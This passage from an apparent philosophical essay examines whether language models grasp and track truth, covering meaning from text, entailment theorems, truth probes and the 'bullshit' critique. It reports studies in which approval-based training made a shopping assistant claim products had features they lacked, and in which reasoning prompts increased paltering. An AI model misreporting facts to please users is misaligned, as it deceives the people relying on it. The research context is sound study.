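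Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that following the rules for "and" isn't enough to give the word its meaning. An electronic circuit called an AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0. It has the structure of "and", but it might control a light in a corridor. The rules give the meaning of "and" only if it joins claims, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have argued that a model's outputs don't express claims.

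The gate has a further problem as an example of meaning. Its behaviour doesn't even settle whether it computes "and":

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern in the table doesn't show which number stands for true. If 1 stands for true, the output is true only when both inputs are, so this is the table for "and". If 0 stands for true, the output is true when at least one input is, so the same table is for "or".

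An inferentialist can answer that reasoning has a direction that the table lacks. Accepting "A and B" entitles someone to accept A, but accepting "A or B" does not. The true value is therefore the one belonging to the sentences that a system goes on to assert and rely on in its conclusions and plans. This is close to Dummett's point that a list of winning positions leaves out the fact that players try to win. The inferentialist's answer solves the problem about "and" and "or", but it doesn't address the objection that the system may be reasoning about nothing.

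Inference alone doesn't seem enough to answer that complaint. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in rivers and taps looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone there knew any chemistry, people would have drawn the same conclusions from "water" as people on Earth did, but their word referred to something else. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that inferences don't determine reference, though some ability to draw them may be necessary for it. A model that has only text also can't make the moves into and out of language that some inferentialists count toward meaning, such as saying "That's red" on seeing a red ball, or stopping the car after thinking "The light is red".

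A word's history can explain why it refers to the Eiffel Tower and not to a twin on another planet, and its role can explain what a speaker understands by it. A theory that uses both looks more promising than one that uses only history or only role. Under such a theory, a text-trained model would have to meet roughly the same standard we apply to people when they talk about elms.

### True without being understood

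The traveller who says "Mbwa anabweka" while a dog is barking has said something true. Green writes, "You can say something true even if you don't know what you are saying." A verdict can also be true when the person giving it doesn't understand it. A visitor who reads no Swahili could copy the answers to a true-or-false quiz from a key, and all his verdicts might be right.

Even if the externalists are right about reference, it doesn't follow that a model understands its verdicts. On their view, "False" said of the Eiffel Tower passage is about the tower, and the verdict is true. But the model may have written the word only because people usually write it after such passages, so the commentary explanation is compatible with inherited reference.

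Reference doesn't guarantee tracking either. Suppose every rivet in the Eiffel Tower is French, but on a twin planet with the same texts, a workman once secretly replaced one rivet in the twin tower with an Italian one, and nobody wrote about it. Models trained the same way on the two planets would end up with the same weights. Both might write "True" after "Every rivet in the Eiffel Tower is French", but only the model here would be right.

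Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case, a community whose language has the same grammar as English and produces the same statistics, but whose words mean wildly different things. A model trained on its texts would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to whether anyone can understand their outputs, only to statistics that correlate with it. An externalist can accept that the weights would be identical and still say that the two models' words mean different things because their histories differ. Similarly, Sita and her double on Twin Earth might have had the same thoughts running through their heads while talking about different liquids.

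The twin rivets don't show that the model fails to understand the sentence. A person who had read all the same books would also be wrong on the twin planet, yet she would understand the sentence. Unlike the visitor copying the quiz answers, she has an idea of what would follow if it were true. She could say that a single Italian rivet would make it false, and that an inspector would have to look at all the rivets to be sure. If a model can do this for new sentences as well as familiar ones, it is more like her than like the visitor. A sceptic who still denies that the model understands needs to say what is missing, and the usual answer is perception.

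### What cameras and sensors would add

Many current models learn from images as well as text, and engineers can connect a model to a camera. This would help with Harnad's problem. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower looks as it does because light from the tower reached a lens, so it gives the model a link to the tower that doesn't pass through anyone's description. A model with a working camera can also respond to present facts, which Putnam's machine couldn't do. Asked whether the palm tree outside has fallen, it could look. For such statements, it would meet the assessment condition much as a person at the window does. (A tool that looks up facts would help in a different way, by giving the model newer text.)

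Perception would also let a model use some expressions that may be meaningless to a model that has only text. Green suggests that "that ball" or "this red", said of something in view, may make sense only to a speaker who can perceive it.

But adding images wouldn't meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection. A model turns a picture into vectors, just as it does a sentence, and they would say that nothing inside it indicates that these vectors came from a tower rather than a protein. Images alone wouldn't refute the commentary explanation either. A model trained on captioned pictures could learn which words people usually put under such pictures, and label a photograph of the replica in Las Vegas "Paris" because most pictures like it have that caption. Researchers would have to test its verdicts on misleading pictures, as they do with misleading wording.

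People also can't use a camera to check most of what they call true or false. No picture shows that three plus five isn't nine, or that a treaty is void. Even for the Eiffel Tower, a camera in Paris can show only that the tower is there today, not that nobody moved it to Rome in 1994 and later brought it back.

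## Whether truth conditions can be learned from text alone

If a word's meaning is largely its role in reasoning, the question is how much of that role a learner could pick up from text. Bender and Koller denied that form alone yields meaning, but allowed that software tests might be a partial exception. These tests contain lines such as "assert 2+3 == 5". A programmer writes such a line expecting it to hold, so it carries information about the value of "2+3". In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues worked out mathematically how much a learner could learn from such lines.

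Ordinary sentences can play the same part. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* that someone who writes "Corgis run" has in effect stated that this sentence is true, which is disquotation again. Likewise, a fact-checker who writes "false" under the passage about the Eiffel Tower has given the passage a truth value. From enough such statements, a learner might work out the truth conditions of sentences, meaning the circumstances in which they would be true.

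### Sorting expressions into piles

Suppose a learner sees only "assert" lines and has to sort expressions by value, without knowing what the digits or the plus sign mean. It starts with each expression in its own pile and merges two piles whenever a line connects them.

| Line | Piles afterwards |
|---|---|
| assert 2+3 == 5 | {2+3, 5} |
| assert 1+5 == 6 | {2+3, 5} and {1+5, 6} |
| assert 4+1 == 2+3 | {2+3, 5, 4+1} and {1+5, 6} |

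The learner now knows that "4+1" and "5" have the same value, although this isn't written on any line. If it reads "assert 5+1 == 6", it can also replace "5" with "2+3" and put "2+3+1" in the second pile.

These lines don't establish that 5 and 6 differ, because a line connecting the two piles might not have come up yet. They also don't establish that the first pile stands for the number five. The piles would be the same if the numerals stood for lengths in centimetres and "+" meant laying rods end to end.

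Variables cause more trouble. Suppose one program contains "x = 5" and then "assert x == 5", and another contains "x = 6" and then "assert x == 6". A learner following the same procedure groups "x" with both 5 and 6, merges the two groups and concludes that 5 equals 6. To avoid this, it has to track each line's context, which is easy when "x = 5" is directly above the assertion but can be harder otherwise.

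### The two theorems

Merrill and colleagues gave their imaginary learner more help than any collection of text would. It can query an oracle, a source that is always right, about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The oracle's yes-or-no answers can show, for example, that 5 and 6 differ.

They count a learner as emulating a class of languages if two programs exist that together do the following for every language in the class. The first program, μ, may question the oracle, and it turns each expression into a summary. The second program, δ, gets two summaries and a context but can't ask anything. For any expressions e and e′ that can occur in a context κ, the programs must satisfy

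e and e′ have the same value in κ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = "same".

Merrill and colleagues' positive theorem is that a learner can emulate all strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Simple sums are like this, but programs with variables are not. The learner uses two programs. The first takes an expression e, goes through possible strings in a fixed order, checking whether each has the same value as e, and returns the position of the first one that does. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches e itself. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value, so the second program only has to compare numbers. Because the language is strongly transparent, the result holds in every context.

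The negative theorem uses simple programs. Each contains a number n and prints either "True" or the result of checking whether n is less than M. M is the same in every program of the language, but the learner isn't given its value, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner queries the oracle on whether "n is less than M" has the same value as "True" when n is 1, 10 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. Both an infinite M and an M of 1,001 would give these answers, but if M is 1,001, "n is less than M" is false when n is 1,001. However many values the learner tries before it stops, an M one greater than the largest of them fits the answers as well as an infinite M does. So no pair of programs can be right about both languages.

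This result is less damaging to language models than it sounds. The learner fails because it has finite evidence about an infinite range, and a person who could only try out values of n would fail for the same reason. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find the cut-off with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The definition of emulation also allows no mistakes, and few people would meet that standard in their own language. Merrill and colleagues say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold.

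Wu and colleagues tested how well actual models learn from such text. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on lines that equate two logical formulas, such as "(T∧F)=(F∨F)", where T and F stand for true and false, ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". No line equated a formula with a bare T or F. They then trained a probe to judge from the model's activations whether two new formulas had the same value, and it was right 98.8% of the time. When they changed the language so that a symbol's surroundings could reverse its value, accuracy fell to 79.9%. Context made the meaning harder to learn, but much of it was still learnable. This is compatible with the theorems, because some languages that aren't transparent can still be emulated.

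Without trivial training lines of the form "a=a", the probe did no better than chance. A particular model may therefore fail to learn from a text that contains enough information in principle.

Equations between formulas are ambiguous in the same way as the electronic gate that could be computing either "and" or "or". If someone swapped T with F and ∧ with ∨ throughout the training text, every correct line would still be correct, so the equations don't determine which formulas are true. Prose offers a clue that the equations lack, because people mostly write sentences they believe to be true.

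### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) start from that habit in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every circumstance where the first is. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" entails "The Eiffel Tower is in France", but not the other way round. An ideal language model has learned the exact probability of every text, and they asked whether one could tell from those probabilities which sentences entail which.

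In their simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe and never say anything else. Then

x entails y if and only if p(x, y) = p(x, x),

where p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y.

Suppose that half of all writers believe the tower is in Paris, a quarter believe it is in Lyon and a quarter in Rome. They can write "It is in Paris", "It is in France" or "It is in Rome", or they can stop. Those who believe in Paris have three options (Paris, France and stopping), so they choose each with probability 1/3. Those who believe in Lyon have two (France and stopping). This gives

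p(Paris, France) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18

p(Paris, Paris) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18.

The two are equal, so "Paris" entails "France". In the other direction,

p(France, Paris) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.056

p(France, France) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.118.

The probabilities differ because writers who believe in Lyon may repeat "France" but never go on to "Paris". The general proof works the same way. Any belief that allows someone to say x and then y equally allows them to repeat x, so the probabilities can match only if every belief that makes x true also makes y true.

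In this example, half the writers are wrong about where the tower is, but a learner would still get the entailment right. It couldn't find out from these probabilities where the tower is, because people with the same beliefs would write the same text if the tower stood in Rome. "True" in this proof means only "true according to the writer". A learner could therefore learn a lot about truth conditions from people's commentary without its verdicts tracking the truth.

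Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues also considered what they call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. The test becomes

p(x, y) ÷ p(x, stop) = p(y, y) ÷ p(y, stop).

The left side compares adding y after x with ending the text after x, and the right side compares repeating y with ending the text after the first y. A writer who has just said that the tower is in Paris tells the reader nothing new by adding that it is in France, just as she would not by repeating herself. Merrill and colleagues later issued a correction because the two sides can also match when y nearly contradicts x, so passing the test does not prove entailment.

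Merrill and colleagues estimate that a learner that calculated these probabilities by counting would need about 10^10 sentences of text, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on, to test four-word sentences, and about 10^17 to test ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences that were not in its training data. But the test depends on how likely a sentence is to be repeated immediately, and people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so pretraining does little to improve a model's estimate of that probability.

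### Writers who repeat themselves

Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using several collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs well above chance, and did so better for models that were better at predicting text. In theory, entailed sentences should have relatively low probabilities because people avoid stating what they have already implied, but on the broad collections the models gave them relatively high ones. The predicted direction held mainly for pairs whose entailment depended on "and" and "or".

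To find out why, Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and Wikipedia for sentences that followed logically from the five sentences before them. Such sentences made up between 0.24% and 1.88% of the text, depending on the source. They roughly estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. Many of the sentences repeated a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer who had found a lemon in his beer added that it was not an orange. Others summed up or drew a conclusion.

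The backwards result shows that the assumption about redundancy is wrong for real text. The text may still contain information about entailment, since the models' probabilities depended on something related to it, but it's less clear what that was. Merrill and colleagues showed that sentence length alone didn't explain the result, but an entailed sentence also tends to share words and subject matter with the one before it, and a model might give it a high probability for that reason. They also point out that the models may have estimated the probabilities badly.

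The 2022 paper has a more general theorem that doesn't assume Gricean speakers. If a difference in meaning between sentences always changes how likely people are to write some text, then the exact probabilities of all texts determine which sentences entail which. It seems safe to assume that meaning affects what people write. However, the proof doesn't give a method for working out the entailments from the probabilities, and there may be no method that a computer could carry out.

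### What context adds

Another obstacle is that people leave out what their listeners can already see. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a ceiling on how often any system could work out what a speaker meant from an utterance alone, however much text it had learned from. The ceiling depends on the uncertainty about the meaning M that remains once the utterance U is known, which they split into two parts:

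H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first part is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who knows the context C, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. In Mandarin, for example, a speaker can ask "Have chewing gum?" without saying who is supposed to have it. Cheng and Cotterell had models recover the pronouns from about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, a fifth of which left the pronoun out. They calculated a ceiling of roughly 94%. A rule that copied any pronoun in the line and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%, and none of the six models did much better, including three also trained on images.

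They present this as support for the 2021 paper's conclusion that text leaves out something needed for meaning. But the ceiling would apply equally to a Mandarin speaker who saw only a single subtitle, even though she would know what the question means. Their definition of context also includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot usually has. The result limits what anyone can recover about a speaker's intention from an isolated line, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can learn what would make a sentence true.

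Truth conditions can also coexist with the patterns that a model learns from text. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) shows that lists of 300 numbers per word can encode an exact truth-conditional vocabulary while keeping most of the variation they acquired from text. It leaves open whether training on text alone would produce such lists.

### Commentary as evidence about truth

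The formal results assume that writers say what they believe, but much real text comes from novelists, advertisers and liars, who write sentences they believe to be false. Code is a favourable case because programmers run their tests and fix the lines that fail, while writers can't check a claim about the Eiffel Tower by running it.

Writers also disagree with one another. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Merrill and colleagues consider text pooled from many authors, where the oracle calls two statements equivalent if at least one author gives them the same value. Suppose Ann rejects both A and B, while Ben either rejects both or accepts only B. The oracle calls A and B equivalent in both cases because Ann gives them the same value, so even unlimited questions can't reveal whether either writer accepts B. Real text is more helpful than this oracle because it often contains clues about who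 is writing.

The word "false" may be especially useful to a learner. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, proves that a program shown only correct statements typically can't learn to recognise incorrect ones, much as the learner with the "assert" lines couldn't tell that 5 and 6 differ. The program can learn this if it also sees examples labelled as incorrect, for any collection of possible languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Fact-checking columns provide such labels. But the proof assumes that the labels are right and leaves open what happens when some are wrong, for example because someone has called an unwelcome truth "false".

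A model can therefore have learned to say "false" from commentary, as the parrot objection holds, and still have learned something about truth. Even if a learner can pick up the patterns around "true" and "false" without checking any passage, those patterns partly reflect what writers believed and what followed from it, so a learner that modelled them closely enough would have to model some of those beliefs and inferences too. Whether its verdicts also tracked the facts would depend on whether the writers' beliefs did. Writers' beliefs about the location of the Eiffel Tower track the facts, because millions of people have seen it in Paris, but their beliefs about a secretly replaced rivet don't.

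## Aiming at truth and aiming at plausible text

A model could learn from text what would make a sentence true and still not use that knowledge to get its verdicts right. People can also differ in whether they use their knowledge this way. One guide at the Eiffel Tower might check every story before she tells it and drop the false ones. Another might tell whichever stories earn the best tips. Most of his stories would also be true, because tourists like hearing things they half remember, and he would say no if someone asked whether the tower had ever moved to Rome.

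Only the first guide aims at truth, in the sense that she tells a story only if she thinks it is true. The second guide does not, although he is fairly accurate and has the concept of truth, since he could sort his stories into true and false if he had to. The first guide would still be aiming at truth even if a bad reference book made half her stories false. To tell the guides apart, a tourist would need to find a popular but false story and see which guide keeps telling it after both know it is false.

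An aim in this sense does not require conscious effort. A model aims at truth if something in it, or in how developers trained it, corrects answers for being false and not only for being unconvincing.

### Indifference to truth

The second guide is doing what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit". A liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and much of it may be. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post about a 2024 paper of the same name by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, quotes Frankfurt's view that what the bullshitter misrepresents is "his enterprise". The second guide, for example, lets tourists think he is teaching them history when he is working for tips.

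Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which involves misleading people about one's aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They are sure that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If the program has no intentions, they argue, then it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, these reflect its design, and its developers designed it to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. They add in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of the argument in Scientific American, that the program is bullshitting even when its text is true, because nothing in the process checks for truth.

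The first half of the argument, that the program has no intentions, doesn't show that its output is independent of the truth. A thermometer has no intentions either, and its reading still depends on the temperature. "Indifferent" can mean that a thing doesn't care about the truth or that its output doesn't depend on the truth, and only the second would support the commentary explanation. Hicks and his co-authors partly anticipate this objection. They grant that a rock can't care about truth either and isn't a bullshitter, but reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like claims. A station sign also produces such text, and what it displays can still depend on whether the train is late. So the argument has to rest on its second half, about what design and training have made the program do.

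Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who observes that models mix plausible falsehoods with truths and then fabricate evidence for both. In her view, "the norm of LLM outputs is plausibility not truth", where a norm is the standard that decides whether an output has succeeded. Someone who asserts that the tower moved to Rome has gone wrong if it didn't, but a novelist can write the same sentence without error. Borg concludes that a model's outputs are meaningful but aren't assertions, so a model's "False" means false, but the model hasn't asserted that the passage is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and deny that the outputs mean anything.

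Cappelen and Dever reply that people are also biased and irrational and talk a good deal of bullshit, yet most theorists still think that people aim at truth. This is a fair answer to the argument that models make too many mistakes to be aiming at truth, but it is less convincing when models fabricate evidence. If a tour guide gets a date wrong and a tourist asks for her source, she can look for one and find out that she was wrong. If she invents a source instead, she isn't aiming at truth on that occasion, however honest she usually is.

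### How training could give a model an aim

Cappelen and Dever also have a positive argument that ChatGPT aims at truth. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Most people who wrote the text on the internet intended to say something true.
2. Because of those intentions, most of the text is true.
3. Training keeps weights that reproduce this text well and changes those that don't, so the finished model produces mostly true text.
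4. A history of keeping what succeeds and discarding what fails can give a thing an aim. Natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood in this way.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that the model's history has given it the aim of producing truths. They admit that neither of the usual accounts of aims, evolution and design, fits a model. It has no ancestors, so it didn't evolve, and its developers didn't choose its weights the way the designer of an orange juicer chooses its parts. But they think evolution is only one example of a more general process. They say it would be "unacceptably anthropocentric" to accept that feedback creates aims in evolution but deny that it does in training.

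That seems right, but it leaves open what counted as success in training. Every heart that natural selection favoured made a thumping noise, yet thumping isn't what hearts are for, because the noise didn't help our ancestors survive. The argument needs truth to have contributed to success in training, as pumping blood contributed to survival, but truth may only have accompanied that success, as the thumping did.

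Pretraining rewards matching the text, true or not. Suppose 70 of 100 passages about broken mirrors promise seven years of bad luck and the other 30 say that nothing will happen. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what the text went on to say. A model that gives bad luck a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of

0.7 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

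A model that gives it only 0.05, because it is false, has an average penalty of

0.7 × (−ln 0.05) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.95) ≈ 2.11.

Training would therefore push the second model towards the superstition. It would also reward a model for keeping the Eiffel Tower in Rome throughout a novel that puts it there. The intentions of novelists, advertisers and hoaxers also helped to produce the training text, so the argument seems to give the model their aims along with everyone else's. Hicks, Humphries and Slater use the same kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. They compare training to artificial selection and suggest that it gave ChatGPT the function of passing for a normal conversation partner.

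Cappelen and Dever could reply that functions belong to the parts of a system. The definition they quote, from the philosopher Karen Neander, is about parts of an organism, such as organs. Training may have kept one part of a network because it stored correct facts, which help to predict the text of encyclopedias, and another because it imitated novelists. This version of the argument is better, but it no longer shows that the model as a whole aims at truth. The word "False" could come from either part, and we can't tell which from the training history alone.

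### Rewards from people's ratings

Training continues after pretraining, when people rate the model's answers. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* illustrates the effect of these ratings with an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A model with only pretraining might complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or a crude insult. After training on ratings that favour neutral answers, it might write "a well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, the user is now asking which likely words users and raters would most approve of.

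Raters approve of true answers as long as they know the truth. They will mark down a model that says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. But if only three in ten raters know that an obscure claim is false and the rest believe it, a model trained to maximize approval should learn to say "True" every time. For a claim like this, training on ratings could be worse than pretraining alone, which would have left "False" some probability.

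*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared what a shopping assistant claimed before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The assistant was built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The user wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the prices. The assistant could see a table of features, which showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the entry out. Another language model classified the assistant's claims.

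| What the table showed | Said the product had the feature, before → after | Said it lacked the feature, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Had the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacked the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

In the remaining cases, the assistant said it wasn't certain. Because the three situations were equally common, we can calculate how often the assistant's claim that the product had the feature matched the table. It did so about 73% of the time before the training and about 39% afterwards, not much better than the one in three that a user would expect without asking.

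The assistant's "no" remained much more reliable. When it said that the product lacked the feature, it was right according to the table about 75% of the time before the training and 79% afterwards, though it said "no" far less often. Users were hoping for a "yes", so an unfounded "no" would not have won their approval. If this carries over to verdicts, a "False" that disappoints the user is better evidence than a "True" that pleases her. For a user who hoped that the claim was false, a "True" would be the better evidence.

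Liang and colleagues also propose a measure of indifference, the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|.

Here r is the correlation between whether the model asserts a statement and the probability it gives that the statement is true when asked in a multiple-choice question. Suppose it gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it asserts only the last two, r is about −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. This low score for asserting the unlikely statements fits Frankfurt's view that a liar isn't indifferent to truth.

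The index compares a model's verdicts with its assertions, because the probability that Liang and colleagues call the model's "internal belief" is the probability of an answer. A model that took both from common opinion would score near 0 without aiming at truth. A high score is more informative. Liang and colleagues found that the training had mostly weakened the link between verdicts and assertions and had not confused the model about the facts.

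The experiment shows the effect ratings can have when they reflect only a user's immediate satisfaction. Developers of commercial chatbots also ask raters to look for errors, and their models are much larger, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a current chatbot misleads its users.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers can also use a program to determine the reward. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how this works for mathematics and code, where software can check a final answer or some of the steps towards it. The model is rewarded if its answer passes, whether or not anyone likes it.

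The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If a model is asked whether the formula always gives a prime, a program that computes the values will reward the answer "False", even if every human rater has tried a dozen cases and believes the claim. Training with such a program connects the word "false" to falsehood far more directly than ratings do. At least for models trained this way, this contradicts the statement in the Scientific American article that nothing in the process checks for truth.

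The connection is only as reliable as the check. If people wrote the answer key, the program will repeat their mistakes. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions will get half the rewards, and code can pass a set of tests and still fail on a case the tests left out. The argument about the heart applies here too, because training selects for passing the check, and being right is one way to pass. The fewer other ways there are, the stronger the case that training gave the model the aim of being right. Even then, the model would have acquired that aim on sums and programs, and we would need separate evidence that it carries over to claims about the Eiffel Tower.

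Proofs show the difference between a model's own claim to be right and an independent check. If a model writes a proof in ordinary prose and adds that it is correct, it may have added this because proofs usually end confidently. If it writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a separate program can check the proof and will accept it only if every step follows from the rules. Shanahan argues that we can trust a theorem prover because its computation mirrors the logic of the problem. He thinks we could fully trust an argument from a language model alone only if we found a mechanism inside the model that does the same.

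A formal check makes that search unnecessary for the theorem itself. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem holds (provided the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant), even if the model chose each step because it looked plausible. An accepted proof therefore reveals little about the model's own verdicts. To test those, researchers could have a model judge several hundred new proofs before running the checker on them. If the checker accepted 90% of the proofs that the model called correct and 10% of those it called faulty, the model's verdicts would be some evidence about proofs that nobody has formalised. If the two rates were nearly equal, the verdicts would provide no such evidence.

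### Tools and senses

A check during training shapes the model's later answers, while a tool lets it find something out when a user asks. Shanahan emphasized this difference in his 2022 paper. He argued that a bare model has no notion of truth, strictly speaking, because it has no access to anything outside itself to check its words against. In his view, a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in response to evidence from the world.

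Some readers took Shanahan to mean that language models could never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he replies that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. For example, a person asked whether a pot of water is full can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. He thinks we can gradually become less cautious about using the word as developers add images, web pages, the ability to run code, and finally a body, real or simulated. His *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) says that such additions make talk of belief more legitimate by strengthening a system's "answerability to" the external world.

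This is a concession to those who think that models can track truth, but the tools differ in what they connect a verdict to. When a model runs a program to test n² + n + 41, the result depends on arithmetic. When it searches the web for the Eiffel Tower, it finds more of what people have written, so its verdict may depend only on newer and better commentary. A camera responds to the scene, but Shanahan's 2022 paper warns that a model may say a picture shows a dog because it contains a kennel.

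A tool also helps only if the model reports what the tool finds, and rewards for approval can teach it not to. After the training, when the shopping assistant's table showed that a product lacked the feature, the assistant still claimed that the product had it about two-thirds of the time.

### Answering at once and reasoning first

At the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind TruthfulQA, gave an account of how chatbots come to answer truthfully, parts of which he describes as speculative. He suggests that when a model answers at once, it usually hasn't weighed the evidence but draws on what people wrote in documents that are relevant to the question and resemble the sources behind truthful answers in post-training. For example, GPT-3.5 could immediately say that Fermat's Last Theorem isn't false, though it surely hadn't gone through the proof, and neither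 have most people who know the theorem is true.

Evans compares this to a vote. Suppose seven gossip sites say that a singer comes from Lyon and three reference works say that she comes from Nantes. A simple count favours Lyon. But if post-training has led the model to give each reference work four times the weight of a gossip site, Nantes wins by 12 to 7, and the model should answer "False" to the claim that she comes from Lyon. He thinks the comparison is incomplete, because models can also do a little reasoning without writing it down, such as working out whether Eisenhower was born before Orwell.

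If Evans is right, the commentary explanation and the truth-tracking explanation can both be partly correct. The model's "False" comes from what people have written, but training has given more weight to writing from the kinds of sources that did well on questions with known answers. The verdict will then usually change with the facts, because what careful sources write changes with them. Evans acknowledges that the verdict will be wrong where nearly all the sources are wrong. Whether this counts as aiming at truth depends on how the developers identified truthful answers in post-training. If they relied on what raters found convincing, the model will have learned to prefer convincing sources.

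Evans thinks that a model's reasoning is more likely to determine its answer when the model writes the reasoning out first. Kempt and Lavie accept that the "stochastic parrot" comparison suited earlier models, but argue that it doesn't fit models that reason this way. Such a model breaks a problem into parts, tries out a line of thought, corrects its mistakes and continues from the corrected text, so unlike a parrot, it gains information from what it has written. They conclude that imitating the process of reasoning can itself be a form of reasoning, even without understanding, although they consider it brittle and lacking in common sense.

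Their argument works well against the claim that models only recombine what they have read. It is weaker against the charge that models are indifferent to truth, and they say that even very advanced models still resemble parrots in not being bound by truth. A lawyer who finds a weak point in a draft speech and rewrites it is reasoning, but her aim may be to make the speech persuasive rather than true.

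Liang and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they prompted models to reason step by step, the answers contained more empty rhetoric and more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An adviser palters if he says that a fund has had strong returns and leaves out the risks. His statement is true, so a test that checked only single statements would miss the problem. The finding is tentative because a language model did most of the labelling and people often disagreed about what counted as bullshit. Many of the models were also older and hadn't been trained to reason using automatically checked answers. Models trained that way may behave differently. Testers could check by telling a model that the user hopes a false claim is true, then seeing whether its reasoning still leads it to answer "False".

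## How predicting text could produce an internal signal for truth

A model that only imitates text might still need to track truth, because a page's accuracy affects what comes next on it. If a page says that the Moon landings were faked and that the Earth is flat, another falsehood is more likely to follow than in an encyclopedia. A critic of the parrot objection can therefore accept its first premise, that a model learns which text follows which, and still reject its conclusion. On this view, a model that predicts human commentary well enough will develop an internal signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones.

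### Probes and truth directions

Researchers look for such a signal with probes, like those used to recover the Othello board. They train a probe on many statements labelled true or false, to predict each label from the model's activations at the statement's last token, then test it on new statements.

A real model has thousands of activations per token in each layer, but two are enough to show the idea. Each statement is then a point on graph paper. Suppose the true statements cluster around (3, 2) and the false ones around (1, 1). An arrow from the centre of the false cluster to the centre of the true one goes 2 to the right and 1 up, and this is the truth direction. To score a statement at the point (a, b), the probe calculates 2a + b, which measures how far along the arrow the point lies. The two centres score 8 and 3, so a probe that splits the difference calls anything above 5.5 true.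 If "The Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome in 1994" lands at (1.2, 0.9), it scores 3.3, and the probe labels it false. (These numbers are invented.)

The boundary in this picture is a straight line. Researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible one might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, report that a linear probe separated true sentences from altered ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers of Meta's Llama 3 8B. That figure doesn't measure how well such a direction works on other subjects and wordings. Because the researchers supplied the labels, the result also doesn't explain why a model trained to predict text would arrange its activations this way.

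### Falsehoods that occur together

Ravfogel and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the rest of the text better.

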